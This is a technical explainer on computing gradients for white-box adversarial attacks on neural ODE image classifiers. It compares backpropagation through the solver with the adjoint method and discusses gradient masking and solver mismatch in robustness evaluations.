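# Adjoint-method and backpropagation-through-solver gradients for attacking neural ODEs

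## Neural ODE classifiers and the gradient an attacker needs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a layer of a neural network whose output is the solution of a differential equation. The layer takes its input as a starting state $z(0)$, lets the state change at a rate that a small neural network $f$ sets, and passes on the state at a fixed end time $T$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,t), \qquad z(0) = \text{input}, \qquad \text{output} = z(T).$$

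Such an equation almost never has a closed-form solution, so a numerical solver approximates $z(T)$ in small steps. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into modern deep learning, though *On Neural Differential Equations* (Kidger, 2021) traces many of its basic elements to work from the 1990s.

Like other neural networks, image classifiers with a neural ODE layer are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. An attacker usually finds one by following the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the input. For an ordinary network, standard software computes this gradient correctly up to rounding. For a neural ODE, the adjoint method and backpropagation through the solver give different results, and an inaccurate gradient can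 make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

### From residual blocks to an ODE block

The neural ODE grew out of the residual network, an architecture in which each block adds a correction to its input: $z_{k+1} = z_k + f_k(z_k)$. The simplest numerical solver, the explicit Euler method, advances a differential equation by the rule

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + h\, f(z_k, t_k),$$

where $h$ is the step size. With $h = 1$ the two formulas coincide, so one Euler step of size 1 is a residual block. A residual network normally has separate weights in every block, while a neural ODE reuses one network $f$ throughout and feeds it the time $t$ as an extra input. That saves parameters. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, Chen and colleagues' ODE model had 0.22 million parameters and a test error of 0.42%, against 0.60 million and 0.41% for the residual network.

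In a complete classifier, a feature extractor $g$ turns the image $x$ into the starting state $z(0) = g(x)$, the ODE block carries it to $z(T)$, and a linear layer turns $z(T)$ into one raw score, or logit, per class. Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues tested two versions in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*. The first follows Chen and colleagues' design. Its feature extractor is a convolution and two residual blocks that shrink the image, $f$ is also a residual block, and time runs from 0 to 1. The second has only a single convolution before the ODE block, so nearly all the processing happens in the ODE block. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two versions misclassified about 8% and 9% of test images, compared with 7.3% for a plain residual network.

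Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to build one. Kidger, who generally advocates neural differential equations, advises against them for image classification because standard networks are easier to work with and likely to do better. Robustness is a stronger attraction, since dynamical systems theory has many results on how far apart two nearby starting points can end up. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) trains the model so that nearby trajectories approach one another. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) makes the smallest change to the weights that keeps the growth of errors under control. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) uses exponents that measure how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. The evidence for each of these defences consists partly of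 failed attacks, so a reader has to judge whether those attacks were any good.

### Solvers, order and tolerance

A fixed-step solver divides the interval from 0 to $T$ into equal steps that the user chooses in advance. Its order states how quickly the error shrinks as the steps do: for a solver of order $p$, halving the step size divides the total error by roughly $2^p$, provided $f$ is smooth and the steps are already small. Euler's method has order 1 and evaluates $f$ once per step. The classical Runge–Kutta method, RK4, has order 4 and evaluates $f$ four times per step:

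$$k_1 = f(z,t), \quad k_2 = f\!\left(z+\tfrac{h}{2}k_1,\, t+\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \quad k_3 = f\!\left(z+\tfrac{h}{2}k_2,\, t+\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \quad k_4 = f(z+hk_3,\, t+h),$$

$$z_{\text{next}} = z + \tfrac{h}{6}\,(k_1 + 2k_2 + 2k_3 + k_4).$$

An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes as it goes. The most common one in this literature is Dormand–Prince, or Dopri5, a fifth-order method. At each step it computes a fifth-order and a fourth-order answer from the same evaluations of $f$ and uses their difference to estimate the error. If the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance, the step-size controller rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the estimate to choose the length of the next. The amount of computation therefore varies with the model and the input. An undated blog post, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations and Adversarial Attacks*, reports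 20 to 30 evaluations of $f$ for a normally trained digit classifier with $T = 1$, and hundreds for the same kind of model after training on adversarial examples.

The solver's settings change the function that a neural ODE classifier computes. Carrara and colleagues trained their models at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ and then varied it. The CIFAR-10 error of the version that relies almost wholly on its ODE block rose from 9.1% at $10^{-4}$ to 11.5% at 10. According to Kidger, a model can also adapt during training to the one solver it has run with, especially a low-order or fixed-step solver, and may fail with another. The target of an attack is therefore the deployed model, meaning the classifier as it runs, with its solver, step sizes and tolerance.

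### Attacks within a budget

The attacks discussed below are white-box, meaning that the adversary knows everything about the classifier except the outcome of any random draws it makes at test time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists the architecture, the weights and the defence as known to the adversary. For a neural ODE, the adversary must also know the solver and its settings. The altered image $x'$ must stay within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$, so that $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$ in an agreed norm, and the attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels $x'$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole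 change.

Within this budget the attacker looks for the input with the highest loss $L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves the image back to the nearest point that the budget allows:

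$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\right).$$

For $\ell_2$ attacks, PGD uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. Both updates depend only on the gradient's direction, so PGD is unaffected if the gradient is ten times too large, but it steps the wrong way if the signs are wrong.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main evidence that PGD is strong. For each of several images, they started it from 100,000 random points inside the budget, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers far above the rest. They conjectured that no other attack relying on input gradients would find much higher losses. Their networks were conventional, so the software computed the gradient correctly, and the conjecture does not apply to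 models whose gradient is computed incorrectly.

PGD can fail even with a correct gradient, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One cause is the usual cross-entropy loss. When the classifier gives the true class a probability very near 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was ineffective for this reason by a constant. This didn't change the model's decisions, but PGD then measured its robustness much more accurately.

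The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids probabilities altogether. It works with the margin between logits $s_i$,

$$\max_{i \neq y} s_i - s_y,$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In its original $\ell_2$ form the attack has no hard budget. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for every image that the model still classifies correctly. Other researchers keep the budget and use the margin as the loss inside PGD, and "CW" in a table of results may refer to either.

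AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Three of them, FAB and two versions of PGD, use gradients, so a faulty gradient weakens all three. Both PGD versions halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn with a margin loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The fourth attack, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

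Another attack that needs no gradient is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted it from the optimisation literature. At each step the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, evaluates the loss a small distance $\delta$ to either side of the current image along each vector, and averages:

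$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta v_i) - L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i .$$

The attacker then moves along $\hat g$ and projects as in PGD. For a neural ODE this requires only forward solves, $2n$ per step, so errors in the backward pass cannot affect the attack. However, the gradient estimate is noisy and the attack takes a great deal of computation.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

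Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. Because an attack may miss some adversarial examples, the measured value is an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful method is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

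The bound can be far from the true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10%, and that of an ImageNet denoising defence from 75% to zero. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Single-step attacks give even looser bounds, and some recent work on neural ODEs relies on them. For example, the FashionMNIST results in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* come from FGSM and a closely related attack.

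The gap is often due to gradient masking, where the model resists attack because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference depended on a form of gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. Two of the three causes they identify apply directly to neural ODEs. Numerical instability can make a gradient incorrect, and a long chain of network evaluations, such as a solver call, can make it vanish or explode. The third cause is randomness in the model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) suspected gradient masking in their own architecture, whose adaptive solvers defeated PGD but not the Carlini–Wagner attack or SPSA.

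Masking leaves some symptoms. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- single-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the model beat attacks with access;
- an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger budget brings no more success.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can pass all five checks and still be robust only because it masks gradients. They studied defences that add random noise, but the same caution applies here. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* reports one such check on MNIST. Accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD with a budget of 0.03, and 89.3% under adversarial examples made on an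 ordinary neural ODE and transferred to the defended one. The direct attack was stronger, so its gradients were of some use. A transfer test cannot show whether better gradients would have pushed the 64.9% lower.

### Training gradients and attack gradients

Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as a single problem with two layers,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

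and it shows the two uses of a gradient side by side. Training, the outer problem, changes the weights $\theta$ and needs $\nabla_\theta L$. An attack is the inner problem: the weights stay fixed and the adversary needs $\nabla_x L$.

Training can work despite a fair amount of error, because it takes thousands of steps on different batches of data and later steps correct earlier ones. Accuracy on held-out data then shows whether it worked. Chen and colleagues loosened the solver tolerance to $10^{-3}$ in their classification experiments without losing performance. Kidger describes the usual test of whether an approximate gradient is acceptable as "Does training seem to be working?" Too much error can still make training fail. *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025) fits a model of the voltage spikes in a nerve cell. When the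 researchers switched to a gradient that relies on solving the equations backwards, with everything else the same, the model stopped producing spikes after the first cycle, a failure easily seen in a plot.

If the input gradient is wrong, PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, and the evaluator then records the image as robust. A wrong gradient cannot produce false successes, because the evaluator can confirm each success by running the deployed model forward on the altered image.

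An attacker doesn't need a perfect gradient, though. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences by running the real model forward and substituting an approximation on the backward pass. The slightly inaccurate gradients still led to adversarial examples, usually after more iterations. But when an attack fails, the attacker can't tell from the failure alone whether the gradient was good enough.

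### Two ways to compute it

Backpropagation through the solver applies the chain rule to each arithmetic operation and call to $f$ in the solver's run. It differentiates the computation that the deployed model performs, but the intermediate values must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

The adjoint method derives a second differential equation from the original one. The solution to this second equation is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at each time, and a solver integrates it from $T$ back to 0. In the version Chen and colleagues popularized, the solver also recomputes the state backwards, so only the final state needs to be stored.

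The main argument for the adjoint method was that it uses less memory. According to *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021), backpropagation needs memory proportional to $MNsL$ for $M$ ODE blocks, $N$ solver steps, $s$ evaluations of $f$ per step and $L$ layers in $f$. The adjoint method needs one stored state per block plus enough memory for a single pass through $f$. Chen and colleagues also had a practical reason to use it, because their solver was old Fortran code that was hard to differentiate automatically. They originally reported that the backward solve took only half as many evaluations of $f$ as the forward solve. A 2026 correction to their paper attributes that figure to a logging bug and puts the ratio at about 0.8.

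The adjoint method can still use much less memory than direct backpropagation. In *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026), which uses Dopri5 on simulated networks of springs, the adjoint method took 1,879 MiB of GPU memory on a 100-node system, while direct backpropagation took 15,954 MiB. Direct backpropagation ran out of memory in another setting, but it was faster wherever it fit, taking 3.5 seconds per training epoch on the 100-node system compared with 5.4 for the adjoint method. Kidger recommends direct backpropagation whenever memory permits and ranks the adjoint method last among the options. Memory use also grows with the number of images in a batch. An attacker can work on one image at a time, and the only drawback is speed, which is not true for someone training a model.

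## Differentiating the solver's own steps

An attacker can differentiate either of two loss functions. One is the loss of the deployed model, $L_h(x)$, whose solver carries the state from $z_0$ to $z_N$ in $N$ arithmetic steps of size $h$. The other is the loss of an ideal model, $L(x)$, in which the state follows the exact solution of the differential equation. No computer can run the ideal model exactly, but the adjoint method approximates the gradient of $L$. Backpropagation through the solver computes the gradient of $L_h$.

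The same choice arises wherever people differentiate simulations. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators of solids, cloth and fluids and classifies each by whether it differentiates the computation that ran, the equation that each step was meant to solve, or the continuous dynamics. The second category matters for implicit solvers, which define each step by an equation and solve it by iteration. An attacker can ignore it when the solver is explicit, as Euler, RK4 and Dopri5 are. Shu and colleagues place the adjoint method of Chen and colleagues with the continuous dynamics.

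### Which gradient an attack needs

A white-box attack succeeds or fails on the deployed model, so it should raise $L_h$. Let $g = \nabla L_h(x)$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g^\top\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, the choice $\delta = \varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$ makes this as large as possible, namely $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If the attacker uses the signs of some other vector $\hat g$, the change is

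$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i|\Big).$$

Each pixel perturbed with the wrong sign reduces the attack's first-order increase in loss by $2\varepsilon|g_i|$. The gradient of the ideal model is therefore good enough if its signs match those of $g$ on the pixels where $|g_i|$ is large, but the attacker has no guarantee that they do.

The deployed gradient is also easier to check. An attacker can nudge the input, run the classifier again and compare the actual change in loss with the change predicted from the gradient. Shu and colleagues point out that this tests the derivative of the computation that ran. If an adjoint gradient fails the test, the cause may be a bug or the expected gap between the ideal model and the deployed one. They add that a continuous adjoint with its own discretisation need not be the gradient of any scalar function,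 so PGD with such a gradient may not be increasing any loss.

There are also arguments for using the ideal gradient. Some defences rest on theorems about the differential equation and promise robustness under any accurate solver, and an attacker may not know which solver the defender will run. The mismatch between the ideal gradient and the solver's own can also be harmless. Shu and colleagues compared the derivative of a simulator's executed iterations with the derivative of the equation those iterations approximate, and found that using the latter hurt results mainly where the solver ran the fewest iterations. They think the choice of gradient determines what can be claimed for a method, but that whether the optimisation works usually depends on other factors.

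Yan, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs*, mention earlier work in which automatic differentiation of certain higher-order discretisations produced oscillating gradients. Such a gradient can be the exact derivative of the deployed model and still fail to guide an attack, which is a form of gradient masking. The attacker may then do better with a surrogate gradient, but first needs the exact one to know that masking is the problem.

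### The backward recursion for Euler's method

A fixed-step solve is a chain of layers, one per step. With Euler's method, each layer turns $z_n$ into $z_{n+1} = z_n + h f(z_n, t_n)$.

Let $J(z_n)$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at step $n$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$. A small change $dz_n$ in the state then changes the next state by $(I + hJ(z_n))\,dz_n$. Let $a_n$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_n$. Since $z_n$ affects the loss only through $z_{n+1}$, the chain rule gives

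$$a_n = \big(I + h\,J(z_n)\big)^{\top} a_{n+1}.$$

The recursion starts from $a_N$, which the attacker gets by ordinary backpropagation through the loss and the final linear layer. It runs down to $a_0$, and ordinary backpropagation through the feature extractor $g(x)$ then converts $a_0$ into the gradient with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x L_h = \Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a_0 .$$

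In a one-dimensional example, $f(z) = z^2$, the solver starts at $z_0 = 1$ and takes two steps of $h = 0.1$, and the loss is the final state, so $a_2 = 1$. The forward pass gives $z_1 = 1.1$ and $z_2 = 1.221$. Since $J(z) = 2z$, the backward pass gives $a_1 = 1 + 0.1 \times 2.2 = 1.22$ and $a_0 = 1.2 \times 1.22 = 1.464$. Starting the forward pass at 1.001 raises the final state by 0.001464, which confirms the result. The ideal model's derivative is 1.5625, because the exact solution at $t = 0.2$ is $z_0/(1 - 0.2z_0)$. Both derivatives are positive, so a sign-based attack would take the same step with either.

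Automatic differentiation computes the product $J^\top a$ by backpropagating the vector $a$ once through $f$, without building the matrix $J$. For a state the size of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $J$ would have more than nine million entries.

The gradient is exact for the program that ran, up to rounding, except at kinks. The ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, has no derivative at zero, and software usually sets the derivative to 0 there. Shu and colleagues give the example $\operatorname{ReLU}(x) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at $x = 0$. This can affect an attack only when the input to a ReLU unit is exactly zero.

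### What a Runge–Kutta step adds

An RK4 step evaluates $f$ four times, at four different inputs. Call these $y_1 = z_n$, $y_2 = z_n + \tfrac h2 k_1$, $y_3 = z_n + \tfrac h2 k_2$ and $y_4 = z_n + h k_3$, and let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of $f$ at $y_i$ and the matching time. Each slope $k_i$ affects the loss through the weighted average that ends the step, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ also affect it through the next evaluation. The backward pass therefore takes the evaluations in reverse order. With $\bar k_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $k_i$,

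$$\begin{aligned}
\bar k_4 &= \tfrac h6\, a_{n+1},\\
\bar k_3 &= \tfrac h3\, a_{n+1} + h\, J_4^\top \bar k_4,\\
\bar k_2 &= \tfrac h3\, a_{n+1} + \tfrac h2\, J_3^\top \bar k_3,\\
\bar k_1 &= \tfrac h6\, a_{n+1} + \tfrac h2\, J_2^\top \bar k_2,\\
a_n &= a_{n+1} + J_1^\top \bar k_1 + J_2^\top \bar k_2 + J_3^\top \bar k_3 + J_4^\top \bar k_4 .
\end{aligned}$$

The software needs to compute each product $J_i^\top \bar k_i$ only once, so backpropagating through an RK4 step takes four backward passes through $f$, one for each forward pass. Other explicit Runge–Kutta methods follow the same pattern with different coefficients.

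The Jacobians are evaluated at the inputs $y_1$ to $y_4$, three of which are intermediate guesses that the solver discards after the step. Someone who saves only the states $z_0, \dots, z_N$ has to recompute the guesses. Solving the adjoint equation with RK4 on the same time grid evaluates $f$'s Jacobian at other points, so it is not a substitute for differentiating the solver's steps. An adaptive solver's step sizes also depend on the image, which adds terms to the gradient that a fixed-step solver doesn't have.

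An attacker doesn't need to write these formulas out. If the solver's code consists of PyTorch or JAX operations, the attacker can mark the image as the variable and call automatic differentiation, as for any other network. However, the term "adjoint" can refer either to this approach or to solving the adjoint equations backwards. *Gradients & Backpropagation*, a documentation page for the PyTorch ODE solver library torchode, uses `AutoDiffAdjoint` for plain backpropagation through the solver and `BacksolveAdjoint` for the method that solves the adjoint equations. Kidger notes that prominent works have also used "the adjoint method" for both approaches, so a robustness paper that reports "adjoint" gradients without further detail may have used either.

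### Cost in time and memory

One backward sweep gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Forward-mode differentiation instead tracks the effect of each input during the solve. It needs no stored history, but its computation grows with the number of inputs, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The backward sweep is therefore the only practical choice for differentiating a single loss with respect to many pixels.

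The backward sweep needs about as many passes through $f$ as the forward solve. With 20 RK4 steps, one gradient takes 80 forward evaluations and 80 backward ones, so 100 iterations of PGD on one image take 16,000 passes. Kidger finds that differentiating the solver's steps is often the fastest way to get the gradient, partly because the whole computation is known before the backward pass begins, so more of it can run in parallel.

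Backpropagating through the solver requires memory to store the forward values, though an attack needs slightly less than training. The weights stay fixed, so the backward pass can skip their gradients, and the software can discard the inputs of linear layers, which only the weight gradients require. If memory still runs out, recomputing parts of the forward pass gives the same gradient with less storage. Kidger and torchode both favor backpropagation when it fits in memory, and Kidger calls its gradients the "gold standard" because they correspond to the model actually in use.

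### When the two gradients agree

Rearranging the Euler recursion gives $(a_{n+1} - a_n)/h = -J(z_n)^\top a_{n+1}$. As $h$ shrinks to zero, this becomes a differential equation,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -J(z(t))^\top a(t),$$

which is the adjoint equation. The deployed gradient therefore approaches the ideal one as the steps get smaller. In the example with $f(z) = z^2$, four steps of 0.05 in place of two steps of 0.1 raise the derivative from 1.464 to 1.507 and cut the gap to the ideal value from 0.099 to 0.055.

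Solving the adjoint equation backwards with Euler steps on the same grid gives a recursion that looks almost the same as backpropagation:

$$a_n = \big(I + h\,J(z_{n+1})\big)^{\top} a_{n+1}.$$

The Jacobian is now evaluated at the state at the end of the step instead of the start. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Onken and Ruthotto, 2020) identifies this one-index shift as the only difference between the two methods for Euler's scheme. Neighbouring states differ by an amount proportional to $h$, so if the Jacobian changes smoothly, each step contributes a discrepancy proportional to $h^2$, and the $T/h$ steps together produce a gap proportional to $h$.

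Yan and colleagues proved this rate for neural ODEs in which $f$ is a graph neural network. With $M$ Euler steps, the gap in the gradient with respect to the state, which an attacker uses, shrinks as $1/M$. For the weights at a single time step it shrinks as $1/M^2$, but those gradients are proportional to the step size. If all steps share the same weights, summing over the steps brings the guaranteed rate back to $1/M$. The comparison assumes that both methods use the same grid and the states of the forward pass. Yan and colleagues warn that the two recursions generally don't correspond this way for higher-order solvers.

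Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs*, compared the backpropagated gradient with that of the ideal model. They proved that for an Euler network with $L$ steps the difference is at most $C/L$, provided that the activation function and its derivative both change at a bounded rate. Their theorem is about weight gradients, but it also covers the attacker's gradient. In their model the image $x$ enters through a weight matrix $U$, and the gradient with respect to $U$ is a constant times $a_0 x^\top$. If that gradient converges for a nonzero image, then $a_0$ converges too, and so does the input gradient, which is a constant times $U^\top a_0$.

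Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, meets the condition on the activation, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. When the input to a ReLU unit crosses zero during a step, the Jacobians at the two ends differ by a fixed amount however short the step, so the discrepancy is proportional to $h$ rather than $h^2$. A few crossings have little effect, but a wide convolutional network can have thousands, and the theorem then provides no guarantee.

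Gao and colleagues tested the rate on MNIST, using Softplus networks with random, untrained weights and between 10 and 1,000 steps. The gradient error fell as $1/L$ at every network width they tried. The constant $C$ depends on the length of the time interval and the size of the weights, and they note that both the state and its gradient can grow exponentially over a long interval. An attacker can therefore expect the two gradients to converge with enough steps, but can't conclude from this result that the ten or twenty steps of a particular trained classifier are enough.

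### Onken and Ruthotto's comparison

Onken and Ruthotto studied how the choice of gradient affects training. In their smallest experiment, they trained a neural ODE to reproduce 30 evenly spaced points on a curve in the plane, over times from 0 to 1.5. Its $f$ cubes the state and passes it through two linear layers with a tanh between them. Both runs started from the same random weights and lasted 300 iterations, but one used the adjoint method with Dopri5 and the other used backpropagation through RK4, with one RK4 step from each data point to the next.

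An iteration took 80.5 milliseconds on average with the adjoint method and 2.0 with backpropagation. As Onken and Ruthotto note, most of that difference comes from the solvers rather than the gradients, because RK4 with 29 fixed steps needs far fewer evaluations of $f$ than Dopri5 did. The number of iterations is better evidence about the gradients. Backpropagation needed roughly a third as many to converge, and it needed fewer in nine of ten random initialisations.

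To find out why, they tested the gradients themselves. Let $F$ be the loss as a function of the weights $\theta$, $\hat g$ the gradient under test, $v$ a random direction and $s$ a small number. They computed

$$E_0(s) = |F(\theta + s v) - F(\theta)|, \qquad E_1(s) = |F(\theta + s v) - F(\theta) - s\, \hat g^\top v| .$$

$E_0$ is the actual change in the loss, and $E_1$ is what remains after subtracting the change that the gradient predicts. If the gradient is right, halving $s$ halves $E_0$ but divides $E_1$ by about four, until rounding error takes over. The backpropagated gradient passed this test at both iterations examined, 14 and 24. The adjoint gradient passed at iteration 14 but failed at iteration 24, where $E_1$ was larger than $E_0$ for every $s$ tried.

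This is a bad failure, because $E_1$ can exceed $E_0$ only if the predicted change has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true size. However, the result comes from a single random direction in one small regression model, and the gradient was taken with respect to the weights, not an input. It shows that an adjoint gradient can be correct at one point in training and useless ten iterations later, but not how often this happens in image classifiers.

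The larger experiments used continuous normalising flows, which are neural ODEs that turn a complicated probability distribution into a normal one. On five public datasets the two methods reached similar losses, and backpropagation through RK4 was faster on four. On BSDS300, a dataset of image patches, it finished in under 14 hours, whereas Onken and Ruthotto stopped the adjoint run after nearly nine days. On the fifth, a particle-physics dataset called HEPMASS, backpropagation needed so much memory that they had to halve the batch size, and training took about 78 hours, compared with about 52 for the adjoint method.

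### Carrying an attack from one solver to another

If accurate solvers all approximate the same ideal model, a gradient computed with one should also work for attacking the model when it runs with another. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *MALI* on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their solver, also called MALI, takes steps that can be undone exactly, so the backward pass can recover the forward states without storing them. This saved enough memory for them to train an ImageNet classifier with neural ODE blocks in place of the residual blocks of ResNet-18, a standard residual network. Hanshu Yan and colleagues had reported in 2019 that neural ODEs resist attacks better than residual networks on small datasets. Zhuang and colleagues attacked their classifier to see whether this was also true on ImageNet.

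They used FGSM, the single-step attack. One solver supplied the gradient, and the same or another solver then classified the altered image. Besides MALI and Dopri5 they used Heun–Euler and RK23, two adaptive Runge–Kutta methods of lower order. With a budget of 1/255, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Gradient from | Classified by MALI | Classified by Heun–Euler | Classified by RK23 | Classified by Dopri5 |
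|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALI | 14.69 | 14.72 | 14.77 | 15.71 |
| Heun–Euler | 14.77 | 14.75 | 14.80 | 15.74 |
| RK23 | 14.82 | 14.77 | 14.79 | 15.69 |
| Dopri5 | 14.82 | 14.78 | 14.79 | 15.15 |

All sixteen values lie between 14.69% and 15.74%. Matching the solvers visibly helps only in the last column, where Dopri5's own gradient lowers accuracy about half a percentage point more than the others do. With a budget of 2/255 that benefit disappears, and every combination falls between 10.38% and 10.78%. The ordinary ResNet-18 scored 13.02% and 9.57% at the two budgets.

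The results are good evidence that attack gradients transfer between solvers when all of them are accurate, but they don't show whether the adjoint method is safe. For the MALI rows, the paper explains that the backward pass recovers each forward state and differentiates that step. For the other three solvers, Zhuang and colleagues name the attack toolbox, advertorch, but do not say whether the gradients came from backpropagation or from a backward adjoint solve. They give tolerances for a separate test of clean accuracy but not for the attack. The table is evidence about the adjoint method only if those three solvers used it, in which case its errors did no harm here.

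The table is weak evidence of robustness. FGSM uses only the signs of one gradient, taken at the unaltered image, so moderate gradient errors hardly affect it. PGD needs gradients at a series of altered images, where the dynamics may be harder to solve. The neural ODE leads ResNet-18 by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points at the smaller budget, and both models already misclassify about 85% of images. A multi-step attack would very likely make both models much less accurate and could easily reverse their order.

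### When the solver is part of the model

Transfer between solvers depends on all of them computing nearly the same function. Zhuang and colleagues also tested their trained model on unaltered images with a range of solvers and settings. With Dopri5, accuracy was 69.71% at a tolerance of 0.01, 68.58% at 0.1 and 52.3% at 1. The model therefore classifies at least 17% of images differently at a tolerance of 1 than at 0.01. An attacker who computes gradients at a tolerance of 0.01 against a classifier deployed at 1 is attacking a noticeably different model.

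Fixed steps show the same thing more clearly. Zhuang and colleagues trained the model with four steps of 0.25. It scored 69.99% with two RK4 steps but only 12.6% with one, below the 21.94% it scored with a single Euler step. A higher-order solver is more accurate only once its steps are short enough, so an attacker cannot judge from its order alone whether it is close to the ideal model. The residual network, which takes a single Euler step per block, is the extreme case. When Zhuang and colleagues treated ResNet-18 as a differential equation and ran it with other discretisations, accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

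A coarse solver can give a good loss value while solving the equation inaccurately. Onken and Ruthotto trained a flow with RK4 steps of 0.25, then evaluated it with a single step of 1.0. The loss improved from 10.45 to 8.92, but when they ran the flow forwards and then backwards, the average error in recovering the starting points rose from about 0.001 to 0.28.

An attacker who has to use gradients from a different solver than the deployed one can first run the model with both solvers on the same clean and perturbed images. If the logits differ noticeably, the gradients are those of a different function, and a failed attack that uses them is poor evidence that the deployed model is robust.

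## Solving the adjoint equation backwards in time

As the steps of an Euler solve shrink, its backpropagation recursion approaches a differential equation for the gradient. The adjoint method solves this equation numerically, regardless of the steps the deployed solver took.

### The adjoint equation

The equation also follows from the dynamics alone, without any solver. Sanz-Serna (2015), in *Symplectic Runge-Kutta schemes for adjoint equations, automatic differentiation, optimal control and more*, gives a short derivation. Take an exact trajectory $z(t)$ and nudge its starting point by a tiny vector $\delta(0)$. To first order, the nudge evolves along the trajectory as

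$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = J(z(t))\,\delta .$$

Now look for a vector $a(t)$ whose inner product with $\delta(t)$ stays constant, whatever the nudge. By the product rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a^\top \delta\big) = \Big(\frac{da}{dt}\Big)^{\!\top}\delta + a^\top J\,\delta = \Big(\frac{da}{dt} + J^\top a\Big)^{\!\top}\delta ,$$

and this is zero for every $\delta$ only if

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -J(z(t))^\top a(t).$$

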